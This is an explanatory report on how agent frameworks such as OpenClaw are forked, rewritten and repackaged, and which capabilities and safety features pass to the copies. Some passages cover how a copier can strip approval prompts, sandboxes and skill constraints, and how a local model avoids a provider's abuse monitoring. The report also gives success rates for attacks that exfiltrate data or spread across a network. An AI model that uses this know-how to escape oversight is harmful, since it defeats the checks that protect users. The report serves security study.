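# How capabilities spread through forks of open-source autonomous agent frameworks

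## What an agent framework is and how it gets copied

An agent framework is a program that lets a language model act. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. The framework adds tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mail account, a memory that outlasts the conversation, a set of permissions, and a loop that keeps calling the model until the task ends. Many frameworks are open source, meaning their owners publish the code and let anyone run it, change it and publish the result. Anyone who copies one gets a working agent without building it, and can then add abilities, remove safeguards or hide malicious code before passing the copy on. Developers call the original project the upstream and the copy a fork, although people use "fork" for several different things.

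### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, was the first framework to reach a mass audience. Demonstrations on social media showed it apparently doing research, writing code and planning travel by itself. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of 15 open-source frameworks on GitHub, a site where developers host and share code. They counted 111,967 new stars for AutoGPT in April 2023 alone. A star is a user's public bookmark, which is a fair measure of attention but a poor measure of use. Interest fell within months, perhaps because AutoGPT tended to repeat the same steps while using up its owner's paid model credits. It also attracted fewer than 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain, a slightly older library for building applications on language models.

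OpenClaw came more than two years later. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it on 24 November 2025 as a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its edit history and found that it started as Warelay, became Clawdis in December and became Clawdbot only in January, though many accounts give Clawdbot as the first name. Anthropic's lawyers then objected to the pun on Claude, the company's model. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. It already had more than 100,000 stars by then, according to the post announcing the final name.

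By late April it had over 360,000, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, a classification of agent frameworks that uses OpenClaw as its main case. AutoGPT's history is a reason not to read much into that number, and what people did with the code is better evidence of use. *ASTELD* reports more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough, and the release of 30 August 2026 had 933 contributors. Most of the evidence on copied frameworks comes from OpenClaw because security firms and academic groups have examined it more closely than any comparable project. But OpenClaw is unusual. Of the eight frameworks compared in *ASTELD*, it was the only one that combined a single all-in-one program, an open marketplace for extensions and installation on the user's own computer. Findings about it are therefore less certain to apply to frameworks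 such as LangGraph, which developers build into their own applications.

### One task, step by step

Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, describes an everyday use of OpenClaw. A man's brother messages him to ask which iPad he bought for their father. The man tells his agent to find the answer and send it, instead of searching his email for the receipt himself. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, divide OpenClaw into four layers, and the request passes through all of them.

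The access layer connects the program to chat services. For instance, it receives the man's instruction from Telegram and converts it into a standard format. The routing layer matches the message to the right agent and conversation, and checks that the sender may give orders there.

The next layer, the business layer, does the actual work. It first assembles the text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this text includes a base prompt, a prompt about the available skills, context files, and any settings specific to the run. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to save space, an agent at first reads only each skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a task matches, and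 opens the attached files only where the instructions call for them.

The framework sends all this, with the man's message, to the model. The model can reply with text or with a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as structured output that names a tool and the parameters to run it with. Here the first output would be a call to search the mail for an iPad receipt. Because the model cannot open a mailbox itself, the framework checks the parameters against the tool's specification, runs the search, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. Once the receipt is in its context, the model produces a second tool call, to message the brother, and the framework sends the message. In the last round, the model produces a short confirmation for the user, and the run ends. The plan (search, read, write to the brother)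 exists only as text that the model generates along the way, and each result can change it. Li and colleagues note that the default settings in the March 2026 version put no limit on the number of rounds.

Some tools are part of the framework. Others come from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

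The storage layer saves the conversation, logs and settings on the user's machine. OpenClaw also keeps two plain-text files that persist across conversations. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and rules of conduct, and MEMORY.md holds what it has learned about its user and tasks. The framework loads both into the model's context at startup, so if the agent has noted which iPad the father owns, it can answer the next question about the iPad without searching.

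In this example, the model chose the steps and the wording, and the framework handled every interaction with the mailbox and the brother's phone. Li and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's tools run with the full privileges of the user's account on the computer. A copy of the code repository includes all of the framework's code, but not the model, which usually runs on a company's servers, or the user's passwords and memory files, which stay in a folder on the user's computer.

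### Where the safety features sit

The same division determines which safety features someone who copies the framework can access. Some are part of the framework and are copied with its code, while others belong to the model or to the company that runs it.

| Safety feature | Where it sits | Can someone who copies only the framework change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model's trained parameters | No, but they can connect a different model |
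| Approval prompts before risky actions | The framework | Yes |
| Allowlists and denylists for commands and tools | The framework | Yes |
| Sandboxes that wall off files and network | The framework | Yes |
| Filters on incoming messages | The framework, or a vendor's service in front of it | Yes in the framework; a vendor's filter they can only avoid |
| Constraints written into skills | The text of the skill | Yes, with a text editor |
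| Abuse monitoring | The company that serves the model | No, but they can change company or run a model themselves |

A model's refusals come from its training, but the framework it runs in also affects how often it carries out an attack. Wang and colleagues ran 205 attack tasks against OpenClaw and five products built on it, and recorded how often the agent carried out the attack. In OpenClaw, attempts to smuggle data out never succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw, Moonshot's own hosted version. The 205 tasks cover 13 categories, so each rate is based on few cases, and a hosted service differs from a local installation in more than its code. Still, a gap that wide is hard to attribute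 to chance, and it means that a model's refusals in a chat window are a weak guide to what it will do inside a given framework.

The framework has its own controls over what the agent can do. An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for a yes. An allowlist lists the commands or tools the agent may use, and a denylist lists those it may not. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to a closed-off environment. OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no network connection and cannot write to its own system files. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* gives example configurations that combine these controls, such as one for a family assistant that can read files but cannot change them or run commands.

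All of these are settings the user can change. The approval rules, for example, sit in a local file on the computer that executes the commands, so a user can loosen them without changing the source code. Many of the settings are also off by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is initially off and commands run on the host computer without prompts. OpenClaw defends this as a deliberate choice for an assistant with a single trusted user, and describes approvals as a guard on what that user intends rather than a barrier against hostile users. An exact copy of OpenClaw therefore starts with few of these restraints in force. Anyone checking whether a fork has weakened the framework's safety needs to compare the fork with those defaults rather than with every feature in the documentation.

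Skills restrain agents more loosely. A file-management skill might include the sentence "require explicit confirmation before deletion". *No Attack Required* (2026), a study of such rules, points out that they are ordinary prose with no formal meaning, so different agents, or the same agent on different runs, may interpret them differently. Anyone who can edit the skill can also delete the sentence.

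Unlike the other features, abuse monitoring cannot be altered by a copier, because it is done by the company that serves the model. That company receives every request the framework sends it, so it can look for signs of misuse and close the account, whatever the copier has changed in the framework. KimiClaw has a simple service-side check. Its web page compares each message with a list of forbidden terms, such as the path of the file that lists a computer's user accounts, and blocks any message that matches before it reaches OpenClaw. But a check on one company's servers covers only the traffic that passes through them. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and also with models on the user's own machine, through a program called Ollama. A copier who uses a local model has no outside company watching, and can also choose a model with weaker refusals.

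### Five routes of copying

OpenClaw's developers record their work with Git, a program that tracks changes to text files, and keep it in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. GitHub defines a commit as one recorded change to a file or set of files, with a unique identifier and a note of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the code within the same repository. A merge applies the changes from one branch to another, and is also how work in a fork gets back to the upstream. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence that OpenClaw uses, lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code. They must keep the copyright notice and the licence text, but they do not have to keep any safety features.

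The simplest way to copy a framework is to make a linked fork, which a user creates under their own account by pressing a button on GitHub. GitHub's *Forks* explains that the copy has its own settings and permissions but stays connected to the original, or upstream, repository, whose name appears below the fork's. Many people make a fork only to prepare a small improvement and offer it back. Anthropic's repository of skills for its agents had 14,697 linked forks when Wu and colleagues collected their data in April 2026.

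A variant fork, or hard fork, is a fork that its developers build into a separate product and do not intend to merge back. For example, TrustClaw's developers took OpenClaw and added a sandbox and OAuth, a method of giving a program access to an account without sharing the password. A variant fork can start with GitHub's "Fork" button, like any other fork. But TrustClaw's repository is private, and GitHub does not allow a fork of a public repository to be made private separately, so TrustClaw cannot be one of the linked forks on OpenClaw's page.

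Someone makes an unlinked copy by downloading the code and uploading it as a new repository, on GitHub or elsewhere, so the platform has no record of where the code came from. One privately run Git server holds such a copy of OpenClaw's files, including a version of its *Agent Loop* page from 19 January 2026 that still uses the name Clawdbot.

A rewrite copies a framework's design without its code. Nanobot, a compact Python program, reproduces the core of OpenClaw, which is written in TypeScript. Finally, a vendor can repackage the framework as its own product. Tencent's QClaw is a version of OpenClaw that lets people control their computers from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw installs OpenClaw with one click. Customers of either product may never see OpenClaw's repository.

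In public debate, people call all five forks. Even specialists use the word inconsistently. The timeline in *ASTELD* lists four OpenClaw "forks", including Nanobot, that emerged within two weeks in early 2026, but a later chapter describes the most prominent early derivatives as fresh implementations. The difference matters when tracing a vulnerability, because a program that shares no code with OpenClaw will not inherit its coding mistakes, though it may well repeat its design mistakes.

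GitHub's fork count, which news reports usually quote, includes only linked forks. Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Forking Without Clicking*, measured the forks this count misses. They searched 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories for pairs that shared a commit or had an identical set of files at some point in their histories. Depending on the test, between 1.6 and 6.8 million repositories were related to another one without any link in GitHub's records. These included several full copies of Linux, because its developers mostly work outside GitHub and copy the code by command. The estimate covers all kinds of software and predates agent frameworks, so the share for OpenClaw could be higher or lower. Neither test would detect a rewrite like Nanobot, which shares no commits or file tree with the project it was modeled on, or a vendor product whose code is not public.

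## How forks are counted and how many contain real changes

GitHub's fork count misses unlinked copies and includes many forks that nobody has changed. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 70,000 forks across more than 100 open-source frameworks. By 15 November 2026, OpenClaw alone had about 87,800 forks, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), a page of daily GitHub statistics. An unchanged fork has the same abilities and safety features as the version its owner copied, so anyone studying how copies diverge must first find the changed ones.

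### From 67,264 forks to 1,126 adaptations

Wu and colleagues studied forks of skill repositories rather than of whole frameworks. On 28 April 2026 they searched GitHub for skill repositories with at least 20,000 stars and 2,000 forks, and kept six whose main product was skills. They then filtered the forks of those six in stages.

| Step | Unit | Number left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
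| List all public forks | Forks | 67,264 | |
| Drop forks with no push later than five minutes after creation | Forks | 6,516 | 9.7% |
| Compare every branch and keep those with commits unique to the fork's owner | Branches | 3,266 | Not comparable |
| Keep branches that change an existing skill | Branches | 1,451 | 44.4% |
| Remove duplicate branches | Branches | 1,220 | 84.1% |
| Keep branches with at least one recognised adaptation | Branches | 1,126 | 92.3% |

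The first filter accounts for most of the forks removed, 60,748 in all, and didn't require anyone to download code. It compares the time a fork was made with the time of its latest push (an upload of commits), both of which GitHub publishes. If someone forked a repository at noon and last pushed at 12:04, Wu and colleagues treated the fork as inactive. The test is rough because it would also exclude a fork made by a script that uploads one change within a minute and never returns, and somebody producing malicious copies in bulk might well work that way.

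Wu and colleagues then compared every branch of each fork with the upstream's default branch, which is normally the main version. A developer may keep the fork's own default branch identical to the upstream, to make updating easier, and put every change on another branch. Anyone who checked only the default branch would record that fork as unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also had to separate the owner's commits from inherited ones. A new fork starts with the upstream's history, so its total number of commits doesn't show how much its owner has done. For example, one fork of NanoClaw, a small rewrite of OpenClaw that runs agents in isolated containers, shows 330 commits on its page, a total that doesn't distinguish new commits from inherited ones. Comparing a fork with the upstream's default branch removes most of the inherited commits but may miss some. A fork may include an unfinished side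 branch that the upstream's developers never merged, and their commits would then look like the fork owner's work. Wu and colleagues therefore discarded every commit that also appeared in another owner's fork of the same repository.

That rule suits a study of original adaptations, but it is a problem for tracing how capabilities spread, because the more widely a change spreads between forks, the more certain the rule is to exclude it. If one developer adds a tool to a fork and ten others merge the same commit into theirs, the rule discards that commit from all eleven forks because they share it.

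The next step removed more than half of the remaining branches. Some only brought in updates from the upstream, and others changed only files outside the skills. Wu and colleagues also excluded whole skills that a fork's owner had added or deleted, because they were studying how people alter existing ones. A fork with ten new skills and no edits to the old ones would not count, although adding a skill is probably the most direct way to give an agent a new ability. The researchers then removed duplicates among each owner's branches. If two branches had the same commits, they kept one, and if one branch contained everything in another, they kept the larger.

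Finally, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, sorted the 1,220 branches into 46 kinds of adaptation, from translated text to loosened constraints. Two of the researchers checked 318 of the branches. In the random part of that sample, they upheld 95.9% of the model's labels, and the model had assigned 83.9% of the labels they settled on. Excluding the 94 branches without any valid label left 1,126.

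At most 1.7% of the 67,264 forks contain a recognised adaptation, because there are 1,126 adaptations and one fork can contribute several branches. By the same reasoning, the 3,266 branches with unique commits belong to at most 4.9% of the forks. If that limit also held for OpenClaw, at most about 4,300 of its 87,800 forks would contain published work of their own. It may not hold, since skills are mostly prose that anyone can edit, while OpenClaw is a large program with thousands of contributors. The adaptations were also unevenly spread across the six repositories. Superpowers supplied 694 of the 1,126, while another repository with 2,764 forks supplied two.

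### What the fork ratio measures

Comparing branches takes time, so people often use the fork ratio, the number of forks divided by the number of stars, as a shortcut. OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) calculated it for OpenClaw and four rewrites on 26 March 2026. Trendshift's figures for 15 November, including those in its *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026), allow a comparison almost eight months later.

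| Project | Forks, 26 March | Fork ratio | Forks, 15 November | Fork ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65,718 | 0.196 | 87,800 | 0.223 |
| NanoClaw | 8,778 | 0.344 | 14,000 | 0.450 |
| ZeroClaw | 3,984 | 0.138 | 4,900 | 0.147 |

Even the fork counts differ between sources. Star History's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026) lists 12,700 forks of NanoClaw on 1 November, 1,300 fewer than Trendshift lists two weeks later. New forks account for little of the gap, since Trendshift records only about 30 in that period. With the lower count, the ratio would be 0.41, still well above the March figure.

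OSSInsight took a high ratio to mean that people build on the code. On this reading, people run ZeroClaw, which is written in Rust for very cheap hardware, without changing it, while they use NanoClaw as a base for other products. OSSInsight thought it likely that most of NanoClaw's forks were customised personal assistants. It conceded that a young project might also attract people who fork it while following a tutorial, and suggested checking again after six months. But it thought that explanation less likely because NanoClaw had only about 62 contributors, against roughly 200 for each of the other rewrites, and it expected people who forked to learn to contribute back more often.

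The ratio has lasted, but NanoClaw's own instructions explain much of it. In one version of the README, the repository's introductory page, the first installation step is to fork the project, so anyone who followed it added to the fork count just by installing the program. Other versions use a plain download instead, so the share of forks created by installation is unknown.

The same README gives some support to OSSInsight's guess. NanoClaw has no configuration files, and users are supposed to have the coding agent Claude Code rewrite their fork to suit them. Many of the forks may therefore lead to modified programs. But some modifications may be too small to make a new product, since one that the README suggests is changing the word that wakes the assistant to "@Bob". The small number of contributors is also weak evidence, because the maintainers accept only security fixes, bug fixes and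 clear improvements into the base program and ask for everything else as skills. People following a tutorial may also have little reason to contribute back.

Automated forking is harder to rule out. Between 16 September and 15 November NanoClaw gained 363 forks, and 208 of them came in the six days from 14 to 19 October. On the other 55 days it averaged fewer than three new forks a day. It gained only 34 stars during the six-day burst, and on 17 October it gained 63 forks and no stars. A script or a class working through an exercise could produce such a burst. Trendshift does not give a cause, but a rush of developers building products on NanoClaw would probably have brought more stars.

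Fake stars can distort the fork ratio, which divides forks by stars. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star as suspicious if it showed at least two of three signs: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, and a burst of at least 50 stars for the repository within an hour. They flagged 16.8% of stars for AutoGPT and 27.7% for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. Some of these stars may come from real users during a surge of interest. If many are fake, the fork ratios of these projects are too low.

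The ratio of forks to stars also changes with a project's age. In February 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reported 179,000 stars and 29,600 forks for OpenClaw, a ratio of 0.165. The ratio was 0.196 in March and 0.207 on 19 May, the latter according to the counts on Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). In the two months to mid-November, OpenClaw gained 2,730 forks and 4,855 stars, or 0.56 forks for every new star. This is probably because people star a project when they first hear of it, and their curiosity fades sooner than the need for forks. In the same two months, OpenClaw merged 31,660 pull requests (proposed changes to the upstream), and outside contributors usually prepare these in a fork. Comparing the ratios of a new project and an older one can therefore be misleading even if both counts are accurate.

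Wu and colleagues' data include both fork counts and the adaptations found, so they allow a more direct check. If a high ratio meant more building, repositories with high ratios should have more adapted branches per 1,000 forks.

| Skill repository | Forks | Fork ratio | Adapted branches | Per 1,000 forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything-claude-code | 26,239 | 0.155 | 155 | 5.9 |
| anthropics/skills | 14,697 | 0.117 | 204 | 13.9 |
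| awesome-claude-skills | 6,186 | 0.109 | 24 | 3.9 |
| vercel-labs/agent-skills | 2,353 | 0.091 | 47 | 20.0 |
| superpowers | 15,025 | 0.087 | 694 | 46.2 |
| mattpocock/skills | 2,764 | 0.069 | 2 | 0.7 |

The six repositories show no such pattern. The one with the highest ratio has few adapted branches for its size, while superpowers, with the second-lowest ratio, has by far the most. Six repositories are too few to prove much, and the count leaves out newly added skills. Still, OSSInsight used totals without examining what the forks contained, and in this sample the totals are a poor guide to that. The fork ratio is more useful for deciding which projects to examine closely than for estimating how many people have changed them.

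### Contributors and shared code

In their study of 15 frameworks, Zhang and colleagues measured adoption by counting people who had written commits or pull requests, rather than by counting forks. They found 12,594 contributors after excluding accounts that looked automated. The median framework had 618, and LangChain had the most, 5,362. Pydantic AI, a much less famous framework, had 42.3 contributors per 1,000 stars, slightly more than LangChain, while MetaGPT had 3.9.

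More than half of early contributors never made a second contribution during the periods studied, and the steepest losses came in the first 30 days. AutoGPT kept fewer than 35% of its early contributors over a year, and LangChain kept about 45%. If people who publish their own forks lose interest at a similar rate, many changed forks will soon have no maintainer, but the study has no data on that.

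It also found that only 590 people had contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, and about 82.5% of them had worked on LangChain. LangChain's code has also spread to other frameworks. CrewAI's developers originally built their framework on LangChain's core, and Langflow includes LangChain components directly. Fork counts don't capture this spread, because a developer can install LangChain as a library without forking it. A change to LangChain could therefore reach more products than a change to a heavily forked repository would.

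Counting contributors also has a weakness as a measure of copying, because it misses the developers of variant forks, who keep their changes for their own product instead of sending them upstream. A framework could have many active variant forks while its small group of contributors shrinks, and the contributor figures would show only the decline.

### Finding copies without a link

Pietri and colleagues looked for unlinked copies using Software Heritage, a public archive that then covered more than 90 million software projects from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. The archive stores each commit once and records which repositories contain it. Git derives a commit's identifier from its contents, so an exact copy has the same identifier on any server. Two repositories that contain the same commit share some history, even if GitHub doesn't list either as a fork of the other.

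Pietri and colleagues' other test, which looks for an identical full set of files, found more of the overlooked repositories because it can also detect files uploaded as a new project without their Git history. It may also detect projects that only started from the same template. They did not claim to know which test comes closest to what developers mean by a fork.

Neither kind of match shows which repository came first. A simple search can also put two unrelated projects in one family, because a repository that combines their histories is related to both. Enough developers combine histories this way that the largest family based on shared commits was 17 times the size of GitHub's largest fork network. With identical file sets, it was 157 times the size. For shared commits, Pietri and colleagues avoided this problem by forming groups in which every member shared history with every other,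 and the giant family disappeared. Someone listing unlinked copies of OpenClaw would need a similar rule, plus dates to work out the direction of copying.

Both tests miss a copy if someone deletes the history and changes a single file before the first upload, because the copy then shares no commit and no complete set of files with the original. Comparing files one by one would reveal the copy, but it would also match unrelated projects that include the same third-party library, so Pietri and colleagues decided against it. Requiring most of the files to match might avoid that problem, but they did not test such a rule.

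Newer research on agents mostly uses these techniques to remove copies. For *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) collected the files that control coding agents from 10,944 GitHub projects. They excluded forks from the start, then removed unlinked copies whose latest commit matched another project's. The second step finds only copies that nobody has developed further, because a single new commit breaks the match. They also downloaded only default branches. They cite a search by Khosravani and Mockus, which also excluded fork copies and covered more than 180 million repositories in World of Code, another large collection of public code. Excluding duplicates makes sense when measuring how many projects use a tool, because thousands of identical copies would distort the result. But it leaves some of the largest datasets on agents with almost no information about forks,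 even though the same matching could be used to list copies instead of discarding them.

Finding copies on other hosts requires searching those hosts. One independent Git server has a copy of ZeroClaw that still includes ZeroClaw Labs' warning that the project's GitHub repository is the only official one. An archive such as Software Heritage can help with the servers it crawls, but its copies may be out of date and it does not cover every server.

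None of these methods can detect private copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often keep private forks of public projects, so public data may understate the most serious commercial use. Changes made by individuals can be just as hard to detect. NanoCo, which maintains NanoClaw, now tells new users to download the code with Git's clone command and invites them to have a coding agent reshape it. Cloning creates no fork on GitHub, so if a user never uploads the modified agent, it appears in no public repository. If a user did fork NanoClaw but kept every change on their own computer, Wu and colleagues' first filter would remove the fork as inactive.

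## What capabilities a copied framework passes on

A copied framework contains most of the software an agent needs apart from the model. Suppose someone forks OpenClaw to build an assistant that checks flat listings every morning and writes to the landlords. The fork contains the scheduler that starts the job, the connections to a browser and a mail account, the loop that works through the listings, the memory system that tracks who has replied, and any skills stored in the repository. The new owner has to supply a model, passwords, and a computer that stays on.

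The framework itself can run on very little hardware. *Lightweight Variants*, a guide to OpenClaw alternatives with figures from 18 October 2026, describes MimiClaw, an OpenClaw-style agent that runs on a $5 microcontroller with 8 MB of working memory. The chip stores the personality and memory files, runs scheduled jobs and controls attached devices. It connects to a language model over Wi-Fi because no model capable of the work would fit on the chip.

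A fork passes on only the part of an agent's capability that comes from the framework, and the model largely determines the upper limit. A fork can therefore become more capable without any change to its code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents repair real software. OpenClaw solved 60.9% of the tasks with the model Qwen 3.6-flash and 79.8% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The owner of an old copy could make a similar gain by changing only the model setting.

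Of the parts a copied framework doesn't include, a good model is usually the hardest to get without a provider's oversight. Buying access is quick, but the provider monitors for abuse. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids this monitoring but needs suitable hardware to run, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

### Four rewrites in two weeks

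Developers who rewrite a framework inherit less than those who fork it, because they have to write every feature again. Even so, four teams opened repositories for rewrites of OpenClaw between 31 January and 13 February 2026. OSSInsight examined the code in late March.

| Program | Language | Size in March 2026 | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | 335 MB repository | Mac Mini or cloud server |
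| nanobot | Python | About 30,000 lines | Small Linux computers, about $50 |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | Over 270,000 lines, 8.8 MB program | Boards costing about $10 |
| PicoClaw | Go | 26 MB repository | Boards costing about $10 |
| NanoClaw | TypeScript | 11 MB repository | Computers and servers that can run containers |

All four projects kept the basic design of an agent that people reach through a chat app and that uses tools for them, but their developers disagreed about what was wrong with OpenClaw.

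The Data Intelligence Lab at the University of Hong Kong wrote nanobot to be easy to read, and advertised "99% fewer lines of code than OpenClaw" in its README. OSSInsight ran the project's own counting script and found 5,551 lines in the core, which covers the loop, tools, conversations and scheduler. But the chat connections, model connections, command line and skills add more than 25,000 lines, bringing the total to about 30,000, roughly 89% fewer than OpenClaw. One developer could still read the core in an afternoon, and the scheduler is only 484 lines of it. It is therefore not hard to reproduce a basic version of what the framework contributes to an agent's capabilities.

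ZeroClaw's developers, who describe themselves as students and members of the Harvard, MIT and Sundai.Club communities, cut RAM use rather than lines of code. By their own measurements, ZeroClaw needs less than 5 MB of RAM, against more than 1 GB for OpenClaw. OSSInsight doubted their claim that OpenClaw takes over 500 seconds to start on a slow processor. The developers also added features, including firmware for Arduino and similar boards. ZeroClaw's memory system halves the weight of an ordinary note every seven days, but notes marked as core keep their full weight.

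Sipeed, a Chinese maker of cheap computer boards, wrote PicoClaw as a single program file that compiles for many kinds of processor. It was inspired by nanobot, which makes it a second-generation copy of the design. NanoClaw's developers built their containerised agents on Anthropic's Agents SDK and kept chat connections, memory and scheduled jobs.

In March, none of the four had anything like OpenClaw's 800 skills, 50 chat connections or well-tested memory management. The gap has since narrowed. *Lightweight Variants* reports that by October ZeroClaw could connect to more than 30 chat and other channels, and nanobot had a web interface and multi-agent workflows.

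Skills have been slower to spread to rewrites. According to the same guide, none of the independent programs it lists can run OpenClaw's skills, plugins or configuration file unchanged. A user could probably adapt a skill by replacing the names of OpenClaw's tools in its text, perhaps with a coding agent's help. Plugins would take more work because they are code. A new OpenClaw skill can therefore work immediately in any fork that keeps the same format, but someone has to convert it before it works in a rewrite.

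### Vendor editions

Companies that repackage OpenClaw supply much of what a plain fork lacks. Someone who installs OpenClaw by itself has to set up Node.js (the software that runs its code), arrange access to a model and connect a chat app. Wang and colleagues describe five editions, all from Chinese companies, that remove some or all of these steps.

| Edition | Company | Where it runs | Work it removes |
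|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | The user's computer | Manual installation, replaced by a desktop app |
| QClaw | Tencent | The user's computer | Connecting WeChat or QQ, and setting up models |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's cloud, or linked to the user's own OpenClaw | Keeping a server running and finding a model |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | MiniMax's cloud | Installation, which takes about ten seconds, and choosing tools |
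| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business | Volcano Engine's cloud | Company-wide set-up and connecting Feishu, a workplace chat app |

These editions mostly make OpenClaw easier to access. QClaw users log in by scanning a code with WeChat and never need a command line. Support for WeChat also matters because China blocks WhatsApp and Telegram, which OpenClaw users commonly rely on. An edition can also change how an agent behaves, as Wang and colleagues showed by running attack tests on OpenClaw and KimiClaw with the same model.

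The cloud editions provide more than any fork because the company also supplies the computing power. But the user then depends on that company, which can change or close the service. Someone with a fork can keep running the old code as long as they can find a model for it.

### The same model in different frameworks

If the model mostly determines how capable an agent can be, changing the framework should make little difference. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open-source frameworks, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each framework ran two agents with identical prompts, one to answer questions and one to check the answers. The 16,495 questions came from three standard collections: BBH (mostly logic puzzles), GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

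The paper reports that 12 frameworks had average scores between 74.57% and 75.94%, although its table of results lists 13 in that range. Most of the others failed because of problems that had little to do with reasoning. Camel kept adding to its record of the conversation until the researchers stopped it after 11 days. AutoGen's agents exchanged so many messages that they used up the study's quota of model requests, and AutoGen scored 4.55% on the maths problems. Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day, largely because it resent long prompts whenever it failed to extract an answer.

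GPT-5.2 can answer most of these questions in a single reply, so a framework has little chance to help, and the test mainly detects frameworks that make the model's answers worse. The maths scores are also hard to interpret. The leading frameworks all scored about 44% on GSM8K, where much older models exceed 90%. Rasheed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's weakness in multi-step calculation, but they also report that the outputs were often just short labels, so the shared set-up may have kept the model from writing out its working.

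Software repair relies more on the framework, because the agent has to search files, edit them and run tests. Zheng and colleagues tested seven frameworks on 350 problems that developers had reported on GitHub, and ran every combination of framework and model three times. Their results for six of the frameworks, including two of the OpenClaw rewrites, were as follows.

| Framework | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
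|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The rewrites scored within four points of OpenClaw in five of the six comparisons, so they reproduced nearly all of its coding ability without its code. Although nanobot has short code, it cost 1.5 to 2 times as much to run as OpenClaw because it sent the model far more text that the provider had not already stored. The choice of framework mattered most with Qwen, the weakest of the three models. With that model, GenericAgent, which its developers designed to keep costs down, scored 24 points lower than Hermes Agent, a general-purpose framework from Nous Research.

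The seventh entry was a copy of GenericAgent whose code a model had rewritten automatically, using a method called Meta-Harness. It scored three to seven points higher than the original. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work, because the method improved the code on the same 350 tasks used to score it.

A small piece of connecting code made a much larger difference than any of these. When OpenClaw had to write out its changes as a patch, a text file listing every altered line, it solved 19.3% of the tasks with GLM 5.1, and 69.1% of its patches were too badly formed to apply. When the test software collected the edited files itself, OpenClaw solved 71.2% with the same model. Some of the paper's authors work for TokenRhythm, which makes a competing framework, but they left it out of the main comparison.

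Small gaps in tests like these can be due to chance, because the same agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for framework) by running seven models in three coding frameworks and repeating many of the runs. On 45 difficult tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Changing the framework also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks whichever framework it used, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

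*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three open-weight models in three frameworks on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the framework 0.3%. The model's share would probably have been higher if the tests had included a weak model alongside the strong ones.

The exceptions are more informative about forks because they show what a change to the framework can do. In Liu and Han's tests with one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two frameworks, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those frameworks on the difficult tasks.

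Lewis (2026) comes closest to testing a fork by comparing two configurations of one framework in *Same Model, Different Harness*. The modified version shortened old tool results as the model's context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With context limited to 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the modified version solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the unmodified version. A fork with these changes could help people who run small models on their own computers, where long contexts take up scarce memory.

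A copied framework can pass on faults too. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three frameworks on 50 command-line tasks and found that each framework tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for instance, often idled until time ran out. A fork that keeps OpenCode's agent loop unchanged will probably have the same fault.

### Security tasks

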